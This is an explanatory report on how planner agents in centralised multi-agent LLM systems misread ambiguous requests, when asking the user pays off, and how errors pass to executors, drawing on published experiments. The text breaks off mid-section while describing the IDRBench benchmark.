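# When the Planner Does Not Ask: Ambiguous Requests in Centralised Multi-Agent LLM Systems

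## Planners, executors and ambiguous requests

Organisations have begun to use software built from large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for long office tasks. In one common design, a central agent called the planner reads the user's request, divides it into smaller tasks and sends each one to another agent, called an executor. When the executors finish, the planner combines their results into one answer.

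This design can fail at the first step, when the planner interprets the request. People write short requests, which often have more than one reading. If the planner picks a reading the user did not mean and does not check, every executor can do competent work on the wrong task. Asking the user would often prevent this, but questions take time and patience, and a planner that asks about everything is of little use. To decide when the planner should ask, it helps to know how such a system turns a request into work.

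### What an agent is

An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as an LLM plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. The agent runs in a loop. The model writes a plan and names an action, such as a database query. The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next step.

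*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formalises this loop. At step *t*, the agent's history *h<sub>t</sub>* contains the task description and every action and result so far, and the model maps this history to the next action. The agent can therefore act only on what its history holds, what the model learned in training and what its tools can fetch. If a user means the fiscal quarter but hasn't written this down anywhere, even a more capable model has to guess, though it may guess better.

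### From request to combined answer

Suppose a finance manager types, "Compare last quarter's European sales with the year before and draft a note for the board." The planner has four executors. The data executor queries the company's databases, the analysis executor computes changes and looks for their causes, the chart executor draws the figures, and the text executor writes the note.

The planner first divides the request into smaller tasks, a step called decomposition. Planners often arrange these tasks in a graph without loops, where each node is a task and each arrow points from one task to another that needs its output (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*). Here the arrows run from data to analysis, and from analysis to both chart and text. The executors do nothing until the planner calls them.

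For each task, the planner then writes a brief, the text that tells an executor what to do. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a web-research product that the AI company Anthropic runs on this design, and lists what a brief needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. In early versions of the product, the planner gave short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", and one executor explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

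The executors, which often see only their own brief, send their results back to the planner. In Anthropic's system, the planner reads these results and decides whether they are enough. If not, it can create more executors or change its strategy. Otherwise, it writes the combined answer. In the sales example, the manager gets a note with a chart.

Engineers call this a hub-and-spoke or centralised system. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines it by its links: messages run from the planner to each executor and back, and no link joins one executor to another. Suppose the data executor finds that the September figures for Spain are missing. That fact reaches the text executor only if the planner passes it on, and for this reason Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the planner as an information bottleneck. (Names vary a good deal. The planner also goes by orchestrator,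 supervisor or lead agent, and executors by workers, subagents or delegates.)

### Why builders choose this design

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives three reasons to use several agents. Executors can work in parallel and so cover more of a problem. They can specialise, each with instructions and a few tools suited to its job, whereas a single agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one. Each executor also works from a smaller context (the text a model processes at once). A customer-support agent that has to read thousands of words of order history gets worse at diagnosing the technical fault, so it makes sense to have an executor read the history and return a two-line summary.

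In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text) as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company advises builders to try a single agent first and, if they need several, to start with the hub-and-spoke pattern in most cases.

Centralised teams do better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team under matched computing budgets. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, but 50.3% lower on a planning task set in the game Minecraft. Based on the execution traces, the Minecraft teams may have done worse because the planner divided work that was already simple. A single agent crafted an item in three quick steps, while the planner split these steps among executors that looked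 up information already visible to them. The sales request looks more like the financial work, which is some reason to think that people will give requests of this sort to planners.

### Planners and routers

A planner differs from a router, which only forwards requests. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes routing as classifying an input and directing it to a specialised follow-up task, whereas an orchestrator breaks a task down, delegates the parts and synthesises the results. A router that received the sales request would label it "finance" and pass it to the finance agent, while a planner writes four new texts.

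When a router forwards the manager's request to the wrong specialist, the specialist still has the manager's own words and may spot the mismatch. A planner replaces those words with its own, so the specialist may not be able to spot the mistake. We can therefore learn something about choosing a recipient from an experiment on routers, but little about writing briefs.

A component's label is an unreliable guide to whether it divides the task, which is the distinction that matters here. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes a router in its documentation as a preprocessing step that typically keeps no conversation history, whereas a supervisor directs work over several turns. But the same documentation lists decomposing the query among a router's key characteristics.

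### What a request can leave open

A request is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that call for different results, and underspecified if it leaves out information the agent needs to do the task as the user wants. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents on long tasks, separates the two and studies only underspecification. In everyday requests they overlap. For example, "last quarter" has two readings because the manager did not say which calendar the company uses.

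The sales request has at least three such openings. The quarter may be fiscal or calendar. "Sales" may mean bookings (the value of contracts signed) or revenue (the income that the accounts recognise). "European" may or may not include the UK. Two options at each point give eight possible comparisons, and a sensible analyst could defend any of them. Suppose the planner sends the data executor this brief: "Pull bookings for the EU countries, July to September, this year and last." The brief is clear, but in writing it the planner has made three choices that the manager left open.

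Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four categories, based on how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks. The categories overlap ("bookings or revenue" could also count as a constraint), but they are useful because a planner may handle one kind of gap well and another badly.

| Kind | What is unclear | Example from Pu and colleagues | In the sales request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as success | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | Should the note report figures or recommend a decision? |
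| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one? | Bookings from the sales database, or revenue from the accounts? |
| Constraint | Limits, dates, thresholds or methods | "List top customers." Top by what measure? | Fiscal or calendar quarter? |
| Context | Background knowledge, jargon or unstated conventions | "Send the report to the team." Which team? | Does this company count the UK as Europe? |

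Many gaps in a request do no harm. Pu and colleagues removed pieces of information from complete tasks, ran agents on what remained, and sorted the results by outcome. The agents always failed without some pieces, succeeded only in some runs without others, and reliably worked out the rest for themselves. Incompleteness alone is therefore a poor reason to interrupt the user.

### Noticing, deciding and carrying the answer through

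To get from an unclear request to a correct result, the planner has to notice the ambiguity, decide whether to ask about it and, if it asks, include the answer in the briefs. Each of these steps can fail separately.

Unclear phrases can be hard to notice because they can look complete. Pu and colleagues compared ways of damaging a request and found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, while deleting information outright could leave a gap that agents recognised. "Last quarter" is similarly vague, and the sentence containing it doesn't appear to be missing anything.

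An agent may also notice the ambiguity and go ahead without asking, which is sometimes the right choice. An observer can't distinguish this from a failure to notice, because no question arrives in either case, so a low rate of questions is hard to interpret. On 100 incomplete tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. We can't tell from these figures how often Gemini failed to notice that something was missing and how often it noticed but didn't ask.

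An agent can get a good answer and still fail to use it properly. When the same researchers had a language model label faults in the runs that contained questions, it flagged problems with integrating the information in 7 to 15% of them, depending on the model, and misinterpreted replies in 8 to 30%. These were single agents, which had the user's reply in their own history. A planner must also pass the reply on to its executors. Suppose the manager replies "fiscal quarter", and the planner includes this in the data brief but not in the chart brief. The figures will be right, but the chart may show the wrong months. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), an earlier framework, divides the problem into when to ask, what to ask and how to respond. In a system with executors, the last part has to include putting the answer in every brief it affects.

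### When a question is worth its cost

Of these steps, the decision to ask has the clearest theory. Let *p* be the chance that the planner's preferred reading is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. Then the planner should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

For the sales request, suppose the planner has a default for each of the three open points, and each default has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so *p* is close to 0.3. Suppose also that the manager loses 60 minutes detecting a wrong note and having it redone, while a message that clears up the open points takes 3 minutes to read and answer. Asking then takes 3 minutes and avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. It saves time on average whenever *p* is above 3/60, or 0.05, so silence is the better choice only if the planner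 is more than 95% sure of its reading.

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before acting. The idea is much older than LLMs: *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966) for it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt it to agents that talk with users. Their agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and computes the expected utility of the best action available now, *V*(*b*), where *b* stands for those probabilities. It then imagines each possible answer to a question *q*, updates the probabilities, and averages the utility of the best action after each answer to get *V*<sub>post</sub>(*b*, *q*). The net value of the question is

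*V*<sub>post</sub>(*b*, *q*) − *V*(*b*) − *c*.

The agent stops asking and acts when no question has a positive net value. The simple rule follows if a correct reading scores 0 and a wrong one scores −*L*. Acting now is then worth −*p* × *L*, and acting after an answer that resolves the ambiguity is worth 0, so the question gains *p* × *L* at a cost of *c*. On this account, a clarification failure occurs when an agent could have asked a question that was worth its cost but instead acted on its uncertain reading.

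A planner can't decide whether to ask from *p* alone. Dong and colleagues tested their method on an animal guessing game, where a right answer earned 1 point, and on medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. At equal uncertainty, a question about the diagnosis is worth ten times as much, but an agent that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level will treat the two alike. Similarly, if the board is going to use the manager's note to decide whether to close a factory, *L* is far more than 60 minutes.

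The loss can also be zero. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave single agents planning problems with missing facts and used a solver to compute what each fact was worth. Their measure, regret, is how much an agent that hasn't learned the fact may still lose if it chooses the plan with the mildest worst case. In one task, learning that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 changes the best route. The regret for not knowing that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40 is zero because the same plan is best either way, although that deadline sounds just as important. Likewise, if the fiscal year at the manager's company runs from January to December, the fiscal and calendar quarters are the same, so there is no point in asking which one the manager meant. But other missing facts can make a plan unworkable. The first plans of four leading models were impossible to carry out on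 58 to 98% of tasks when the agents had to ask for the facts, compared with 5 to 28% when they received everything at the start.

Counting questions is too crude a measure of *c*. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) assigns one unit to every question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. The company's fiscal calendar, for example, is probably on file, and a planner should check before it asks the manager. In the paper's customer-service tests, again on single agents, a limit of one to three questions cut this total by 36 to 73% and kept 86 to 94% of the task reward that the agents earned with unlimited questions. Apparently, many of the questions had helped very little.

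The simple rule assumes that the answer will resolve the ambiguity, but people's answers do not always do so. In sessions with 19 participants, Tang and colleagues found that after an agent had submitted a wrong plan, 43% of human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user, a language model that holds the missing information and answers in a person's place. Experiments that rely on such simulated users may therefore overstate how much asking helps. If an answer is expected to leave a chance *p*′ of error, the expected gain from asking is (*p* − *p*′) × *L*. An answer that reduces the manager's chance of error from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth 12 minutes instead of 18, which is still four times as long as asking takes.

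## How a planner's misreading reaches the executors

Suppose the planner in the sales example doesn't ask. It correctly guesses that the manager wants bookings for the EU countries, but it takes "last quarter" to mean July to September. The manager meant the fiscal quarter, which at this company runs from August to October, so the note covers the wrong period.

### From eight readings to one

The request could mean eight different comparisons, but the planner never had to list them. The planner needed dates for the database query, so it used the ones "last quarter" usually means. An analyst who did the same might add, "I've assumed you mean the calendar quarter." The planner's brief to the data executor contains only "July to September", just as it would if the manager had supplied the dates.

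From here on, only the planner has access to the words "last quarter". The data executor receives three months, a region and a measure, runs the query and returns a correct table. The analysis executor finds that bookings rose by 12% and traces most of the rise to Germany. The chart executor plots the same months. None of the executors has made a mistake, but the table, explanation and chart all support an answer about the wrong quarter.

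The text executor may even repeat the manager's own words. If the planner asks it for "a board note on European sales last quarter" and attaches the analysis, the heading will match the request but the figures will cover the wrong months, so a manager who skims the note has little reason to object.

The planner then reviews the results. It can check that all four have arrived, that the chart agrees with the text, and that both cover the months in the plan, and all of these checks pass. To catch the error, the planner would have to compare the note with the request and reconsider its interpretation, which it never recorded as a choice.

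Some features of real systems make the error harder to undo. In the research product Anthropic describes, the planner saves its plan to a separate memory at the start of a run, because the software truncates the planner's context once it passes 200,000 tokens. The saved plan already contains the planner's interpretation. In the 2025 version, the planner couldn't steer executors while they worked and had to wait for each set to finish. If it found the fiscal calendar halfway through, executors already running would continue with the wrong months. Before the product returns its report, another agent matches the claims to their sources. The sales note would pass this check too, since every figure in it comes from the company's database.

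### Vague briefs and wrong briefs

Anthropic had a different problem with vague briefs, and responded by teaching its planner to write more detailed ones. Detailed briefs make executors more reliable at carrying out what the planner has decided, but they don't correct a planner's misreading and may hide it. When the executors returned work on two different semiconductor shortages, the mismatch was a sign that the instruction had two readings. If the planner had written "research the 2021 car-chip shortage" in every brief, the results would have been consistent, but a user who cared about 2025 would have been no better off.

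An executor given a vague brief can still guess correctly. *OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted ambiguous instructions into a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent reached the right final answer in 30% of 30 runs (confidence interval 13 to 47%). When a tool was made to fail instead, the agent recovered every time by doing the calculation by hand. An ambiguous instruction is harder to notice than a broken tool because it produces no error message. The ambiguities were in the agent's instructions, not in a user's request, so the 30% doesn't measure how often executors correct a planner's misreading. Executors probably recover less often when the brief is precise but wrong, because it contains no ambiguity for them to notice.

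Briefs can also mislead by leaving things out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request accurately to a booking agent, but without a departure city or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

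The example is invented, but *PerspectiveGap* (2026) found the same kind of omission when models wrote prompts for other agents. Some prompts looked clean but lacked background the receiving agent needed to do or judge the work. Others sent one agent the instructions for another agent's file. The models did not reliably work out what each role had to know.

An executor that could see the user's request might spot such problems, but builders often withhold it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system whose executors never see the original task. This was meant to keep each executor's job small and simple enough for a cheap model (GPT-4o mini in most tests) working under a stronger planner. That is an advantage, but it leaves the executors unable to check the planner's reading against the request.

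VERIMAP's planner also writes the tests that each result must pass, either as short Python programs or as instructions to a checking agent. These tests can catch an executor's mistakes, but they are based on the planner's reading of the request. For the sales task, the planner might require every row to fall between 1 July and 30 September, in which case the wrong table would pass. If an executor knew the company's fiscal calendar and pulled August to October, the test would reject the right table and make the executor try again. The system makes a new plan only when a task keeps failing its tests, so a misreading is not reconsidered if the results pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies heavily on its planner's ability.

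Hub-and-spoke systems generally share this weakness. Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that a planner's poor decomposition of a task affects everything downstream, and that LLM agents typically accept a flawed input as valid where a human colleague might question it. Their 2026 report summarises a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. According to that summary, a flawed plan in the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

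### When planners changed the question

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) recorded what planners added to real requests and what happened next. They used four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and the smaller open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Every request asked for several facts of one kind. The four datasets covered books' publication years, Nobel laureates' ages when they won, countries' GDP growth, and commercial products' launch years.

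Each model worked in four setups. In the first it had no tools, and in the second it was a single agent with web search. In the third, "forced delegation", a planner without web search had to pass each fact to an executor that could search. In the fourth, "optional delegation", the planner could also answer from memory. Planner and executor ran the same model, and each executor started with an empty context and returned only its final answer to the planner. The researchers also divided the facts by date, so that half of the comparison covered events after the models' training data ended (the "cutoff").

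| Setup | Average accuracy, facts before the cutoff | Average accuracy, facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did not reduce accuracy on older facts on average, but it reduced accuracy on newer facts by nine percentage points, although the executors had the same search tool as the single agent. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. Qwen, usually the weakest model on its own, did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy. On GDP growth in 2025, it fell from 0.89 alone to 0.35 under forced delegation.

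The book questions bear most directly on ambiguity because their wording leaves the medium open. The paper quotes the request as "Determine the release year for each of the following", followed by a list of titles, and "release year" suits a song or a film at least as well as a book. When a novel and a song shared a title, the request had two readings with different answers, and the researchers counted only the book's year as correct. An illustration in the paper's introduction includes the word "books", but the grading instructions count "book" or "novel" as a detail that the planner added, so the actual request probably didn't contain it.

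*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and also a song by Lord Huron. GPT-5, acting as planner, told an executor to find the song's release year. The executor correctly answered 2015, but that was the wrong answer to the original request.

A request about *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, led to a more worrying error. GPT-5, the planner, instructed the executor to find the most notable film or short film with that title. The executor's search results showed the novel three times, but it still guessed 1913, and the planner put that year in the final answer. An executor may therefore follow its instructions even when its search results contain evidence against them.

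To see how common such additions were, the researchers had another model compare the first brief about each book with the original request. GPT-5 made the most additions, and under forced delegation it specified the medium for up to 98% of the older books. The table shows how often the added medium was correct. For single agents, the figures refer to the first search query instead of a brief.

| Model | Single agent, older → newer books | Forced delegation, older → newer books | Optional delegation, older → newer books |
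|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% → 63% | 93% → 6% | 76% → 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% → 28% | 58% → 21% | 51% → 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% → no figure | 69% → 22% | 81% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 70% → 0% |

Similarly, most of the authors' names that planners added to briefs about older books were correct, but every name added to a brief about a newer book was wrong, although GPT-5 added far fewer of them. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that planners fill in details from prior knowledge. This works for a familiar book, but a planner can mistake an unfamiliar title for that of a familiar song or film.

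The division of labour makes this worse. The planner decided what each title referred to, but only the executor could look it up. The single agent did both jobs, so it could guess wrongly in a search query, read the results and think again. Claude illustrates the difference. Every medium that it added for newer books was wrong in all three setups, yet as a single agent it still got 90% of those books right, compared with 81% under forced delegation. (These are percentages of the additions a model made, so a 0% may rest on few cases.)

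The planners' instructions may explain part of the result. The researchers told planners, but not single agents, to make each subproblem "self-contained", which encourages a planner to add a medium or an author. A brief about one title also leaves out the clue that the other titles on the list were books too. But builders have good reason to want self-contained briefs, because the executor receives no other information. The added details also sometimes help. When a planner named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, the executor found the right book.

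Misreadings account for only part of the lost accuracy. Averaged over the four models, forced delegation lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on newer books and 3 on older ones, which fits the pattern of wrong details. But it also lowered accuracy by 12 points on GDP growth in 2025, where the medium was never in doubt. On these questions, information often got lost on the way back to the planner. In one case, a planner told an executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visits. The executor didn't report this, so the planner kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

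Across the datasets, websites refused 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the items affected by a refusal correctly, compared with 54% under forced and 52% under optional delegation. Some of this gap may arise because the setups met refusals on different items. Even so, the missing feedback also matters for misreadings. If the data executor notices in the company's own reports that the quarter ends in October, the planner will learn this only if the executor includes it in its final answer.

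Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix the problem with two extra instructions. First, they instructed executors to report any page they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy on the newer GDP figures rose from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation, still far below the single agent's 0.89. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62. Instructing agents not to repeat equivalent searches had little effect.

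The researchers did not test a fix for wrong details. They argue that a ban on assumptions would also remove the helpful ones, as with *Sebring*. No agent could ask the user what kind of work a title referred to, so the experiment shows the harm a misreading can do but not how much of it a question would have prevented. The evidence on newer books is also limited, with 100 titles in 20 requests. Newer models will know these books but will have the same problem with books published after their own training ends.

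### The arithmetic of a misreading

A small model shows how much of a system's failure can come from the planner's first step. Let *m* be the probability that the planner misreads the request, *k* the number of executors, and *e* the probability that each executor carries out its brief correctly. Assume that a misreading always ruins the result, that every executor's part is needed, and that the executors fail independently of one another. The system then succeeds with probability

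(1 − *m*) × *e*<sup>*k*</sup>.

In the sales example, *m* was close to 0.3. With four executors that are each 95% reliable, the chance of a correct note is 0.7 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 57%. Perfect executors would raise it only to 70%, because they would still carry out the wrong task 30% of the time. If the planner cut *m* to 0.05, for instance by asking the manager a good question, the original executors would deliver a correct note 77% of the time.

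The executors' reliability can still matter more than the planner's reading. Making every executor one percentage point more reliable adds about 2.4 points to the system's success here, whereas taking one point off *m* adds only 0.8. But each executor can improve by only 5 points, while *m* can fall by 30. In general, removing all misreadings gains *m* × *e*<sup>*k*</sup>, and removing all executor errors gains (1 − *m*) × (1 − *e*<sup>*k*</sup>). The first gain is larger when *e*<sup>*k*</sup> is greater than 1 − *m*, that is, when the executors are more likely to all succeed than the planner is to read the request correctly. At the values above, this holds for up to six executors. With twenty, the chance that all of them succeed is only 36%, so a builder would do better to work on the executors first.

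The independence assumption matters little. Executors that run the same model will often fail on the same requests, which makes the chance that all four succeed higher than 0.95<sup>4</sup>. That chance would be 0.80 if their failures never overlapped and 0.95 if they always failed together, so the system would succeed between 56% and 67% of the time. The ceiling is 0.70 in both cases.

A more important assumption is that the agents never recover from a misreading. If they correct it with probability *r*, and the executors then work as reliably as before, the first factor becomes 1 − *m* + *m* × *r*. With the 30% success rate from *OrchestraBench* as a hopeful value for *r*, the result rises from 0.57 to 0.64. That is a useful gain, but smaller than the one from cutting *m* to 0.05.

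It may seem that success among the executors should count in favour of the planner's reading. If four agents finish their work without trouble and their results agree, surely they were doing the right thing? Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation, shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose executors are just as good at carrying out a wrong brief as a right one. Given that all four succeed at their briefs, the probability that the planner misread the request is

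*m* × *e*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*m* × *e*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *m*) × *e*<sup>*k*</sup>) = *m*.

The *e*<sup>*k*</sup> cancels, so the planner is as likely to be wrong after all the executors report success as it was before they started, which is 30%. Having forty executors would not change this, because they all received the quarter from the planner and their agreement adds no evidence that it is the right one.

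Success does become evidence that the planner read the request correctly if the wrong task is harder to carry out. Suppose each executor succeeds at a wrong brief only 80% of the time, perhaps because the database holds incomplete data for those months. If all four succeed, the chance of a misreading falls from 30% to about 18%, and if any fail, the planner should suspect a misreading. There was such a signal in the *The Calamity Club* example, where the executor had to guess at a film while its search results kept showing a book. But the guess looked like any other answer when it reached the planner. Querying the wrong quarter in a well-kept sales database would probably produce no signal.

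The planner would learn something by showing the original request to several executors and comparing their readings, especially if they disagreed. But agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model, which many systems use as executors, are likely to overlap even more. If one copy misreads "last quarter" by taking its usual meaning, the others probably will too.

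### What a planner's checks can catch

There is also evidence, however, that a central planner makes a team safer. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams and found that a central planner limited the damage from executors' errors. Their main measure of this, "trace-level error amplification", uses the agents' recorded work to estimate how much extra effort coordination failures caused. A single agent scores 1 by definition. The latest version of the paper covers 260 configurations on six sets of tasks.

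| Design | How the agents communicate | Trace-level error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralised | Executors deal only with the planner | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Through the planner, with some direct links | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent | Not at all; software joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% |

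The figure of 17.2 is a trace-level measure and does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent, and report values of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams. So the hub seems to protect a team from the worst effects of uncoordinated work, but the benefit in finished tasks is much smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

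Kim and colleagues attribute the protection to checking. In a centralised team, the planner compares the executors' reasoning before combining their work. The contradiction rate was 9.1% in centralised teams, compared with 12 to 19% at baseline. The rate of failures to use information the agents had already established was 8.3%, compared with 16 to 25%. Across the designs in which agents check one another's work, factual errors fell by 23% on average, and by 31% on financial analysis, the kind of task most like the sales request.

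Such checks could help the planner in the sales example. If the chart executor plotted thousands of euros as millions, the chart would disagree with the text. If the analysis executor did not cover both years of the comparison, the planner would detect the gap. If checking catches half of the executors' errors, *e* rises from 0.95 to 0.975 and the chance of a correct note rises from 0.57 to 0.63, but the ceiling is still 0.70.

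The wrong quarter gets through because these checks look for mismatches. Kim and colleagues sorted errors into contradictions, accumulated numerical mistakes, omissions of established context, and coordination failures. A misreading that the whole team shares needn't produce any of these. The table, the analysis, the chart and the note all cover July to September, so they are consistent with one another even though the quarter is wrong.

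In those experiments, contradictory material made up a median of 2.3% of the agents' output in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. But agreement between the executors' results is evidence about how well they did the task they were given, not about whether the planner understood the request. A planner that confused the two would grow more confident in the sales note for no good reason.

Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend checking the finished work against the user's original words. This would catch an executor that drifted off the task, or a plan that left out the board note. It is less likely to catch the wrong quarter if the planner does the checking, because the request gives the period only as "last quarter", and a model that first took this to mean July to September will probably do so again.

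## The case for asking before the task is divided

The manager could have settled the meaning of "last quarter" in a moment, so one remedy is for the planner to ask before it writes any brief, when a correction takes the least work. If the manager replies "fiscal quarter", the planner puts August to October into every brief that needs the dates before any executor starts work. If the same reply arrives after the note is finished, the data executor has to run its query again and the other three have to redo their parts.

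The planner is also the agent best placed to ask. It has the manager's own words and a way to reach the manager, and the executors usually have neither. If the planner left the dates vague and relied on the executors to ask, the manager might have to answer the same question several times. And someone who has just typed a request is probably still at the screen, but may not be half an hour later.

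"Deep research" products search the web at length and write long reports, so half an hour is a realistic wait. A user can correct a misunderstanding at once in ordinary chat, but in deep research they may discover it only after a long and expensive run, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *IntentRL*. *IntentRL* gives the hypothetical example of a product manager who asks for a report on deep research agents, cares only about commercial products, and receives an account of a technical method.

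### The checkpoint, step by step

A clarification checkpoint is a fixed point where an agent must judge whether to ask a question before work continues. At a checkpoint for the sales request, the planner starts by listing the eight readings instead of adopting the first one it generates.

Next, the planner checks whether the readings lead to different plans, and looks up what it can. The company's calendar shows that the fiscal quarter ran from August to October, so fiscal and calendar quarters need different data. Bookings and revenue come from different systems. But if the company sold nothing in the UK in either year, it makes no difference whether "European" includes the UK, and the planner can drop that point. If each of the two remaining defaults has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a misreading is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If a wrong note wastes 60 minutes, the expected loss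 is 11.4 minutes, well above the 3 minutes a question takes.

The planner then asks one question that covers both points: "Should I compare bookings for the fiscal quarter (August to October), or did you want the calendar quarter or recognised revenue?" The manager can answer in a few words and see what the planner will do by default.

The planner writes the answer into a specification, a short statement of what the whole job requires. In this case, the specification needs separate lines for the period, the measure and the region, each noting whether the manager confirmed the choice or the planner assumed it. It should also include the manager's exact reply, in case the planner has misread it.

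The planner divides the task only at this point, and it copies the relevant lines of the specification into each brief, so the chart executor gets the same months as the data executor. The planner can later check the results against the confirmed period.

### Two early versions

In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) addressed "fake success", where an agent appears to finish a task but misses what the user wanted. They wrote IN3, a collection of mostly vague tasks, and used it to train a small model that asks about missing details and then summarises the user's goal. They put this model in front of XAgent, which divides a task into subtasks and works through them with tools.

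The answers changed how XAgent divided the work. On ten vague tasks, clarifying the request cut the share of subtasks that users judged unnecessary from 22% to 2%. The share that were too general fell from 22% to zero. However, the researchers chose only tasks that their model had correctly recognised as vague, and they didn't measure whether the finished work was better. The model was also weak at recognising vagueness. It was right on 85% of the test tasks, but 88% of those tasks were vague, so always answering "vague" would have been slightly more accurate.

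*Ask-before-Plan* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) split travel planning among three agents. An execution agent searched for flights, hotels and so on. A clarification agent read the conversation and the search results and decided whether to ask the user a question. Once nothing was left to clarify, a planning agent wrote the itinerary. Most of the 1,000 test requests lacked a detail, such as the departure date, or were for something unavailable.

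With clarification, the system delivered an itinerary for 98.8% of requests, compared with 93.3% without it. The itineraries met 19.2% of the users' firm requirements (such as budget and room type), up from 8.4%. But only one itinerary in 1,000 passed every check, compared with none without clarification. The planning agent ran on GPT-3.5, which could rarely produce a valid itinerary even from a complete request. In the formula (1 − *m*) × *e*<sup>*k*</sup>, *e*<sup>*k*</sup> is therefore close to zero, so a better reading of the request can do little to improve the result.

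### Clarifying steps in deep research products

Commercial deep research products, including those of OpenAI and Qwen, now typically include a clarifying step before the research begins, according to Luo and colleagues. Developers who use OpenAI's research model through its API have to add this step themselves. OpenAI's guide *Deep research* warns that the model expects a complete prompt, won't ask for missing information and "simply starts researching based on the input it receives". The model also plans its own sub-questions (OpenAI, 2025), so any ambiguity in the prompt carries over into how it divides the task.

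The guide suggests that a smaller, faster model could ask the questions and another step could rewrite the prompt. Both steps are optional if the prompt is already detailed. In an example from OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook*, a clarifying agent has instructions to ask two or three questions before the research agent starts.

LangChain's *Open Deep Research* has a built-in checkpoint for clarifying the request. A chat model first asks the user for more context if necessary, and the system then writes a "research brief" that specifies the whole job. A supervisor divides the brief among several researchers, and a reporter combines their findings. The supervisor will pass on any misreading in the brief, so the system has to ask the user before it writes the brief.

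### What early questions gained

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much questions help in LangChain's workflow, which, unlike the systems behind much of the evidence on clarification, has a planner that divides the task. The researchers took 100 detailed research requests, each paired with a finished report, and had a language model shorten the requests by 10 to 90%. The system could use up to one turn of questions during planning, three during research and one during writing. A simulated user answered from the paired report, and the researchers averaged five measures of how closely the new report matched the paired one.

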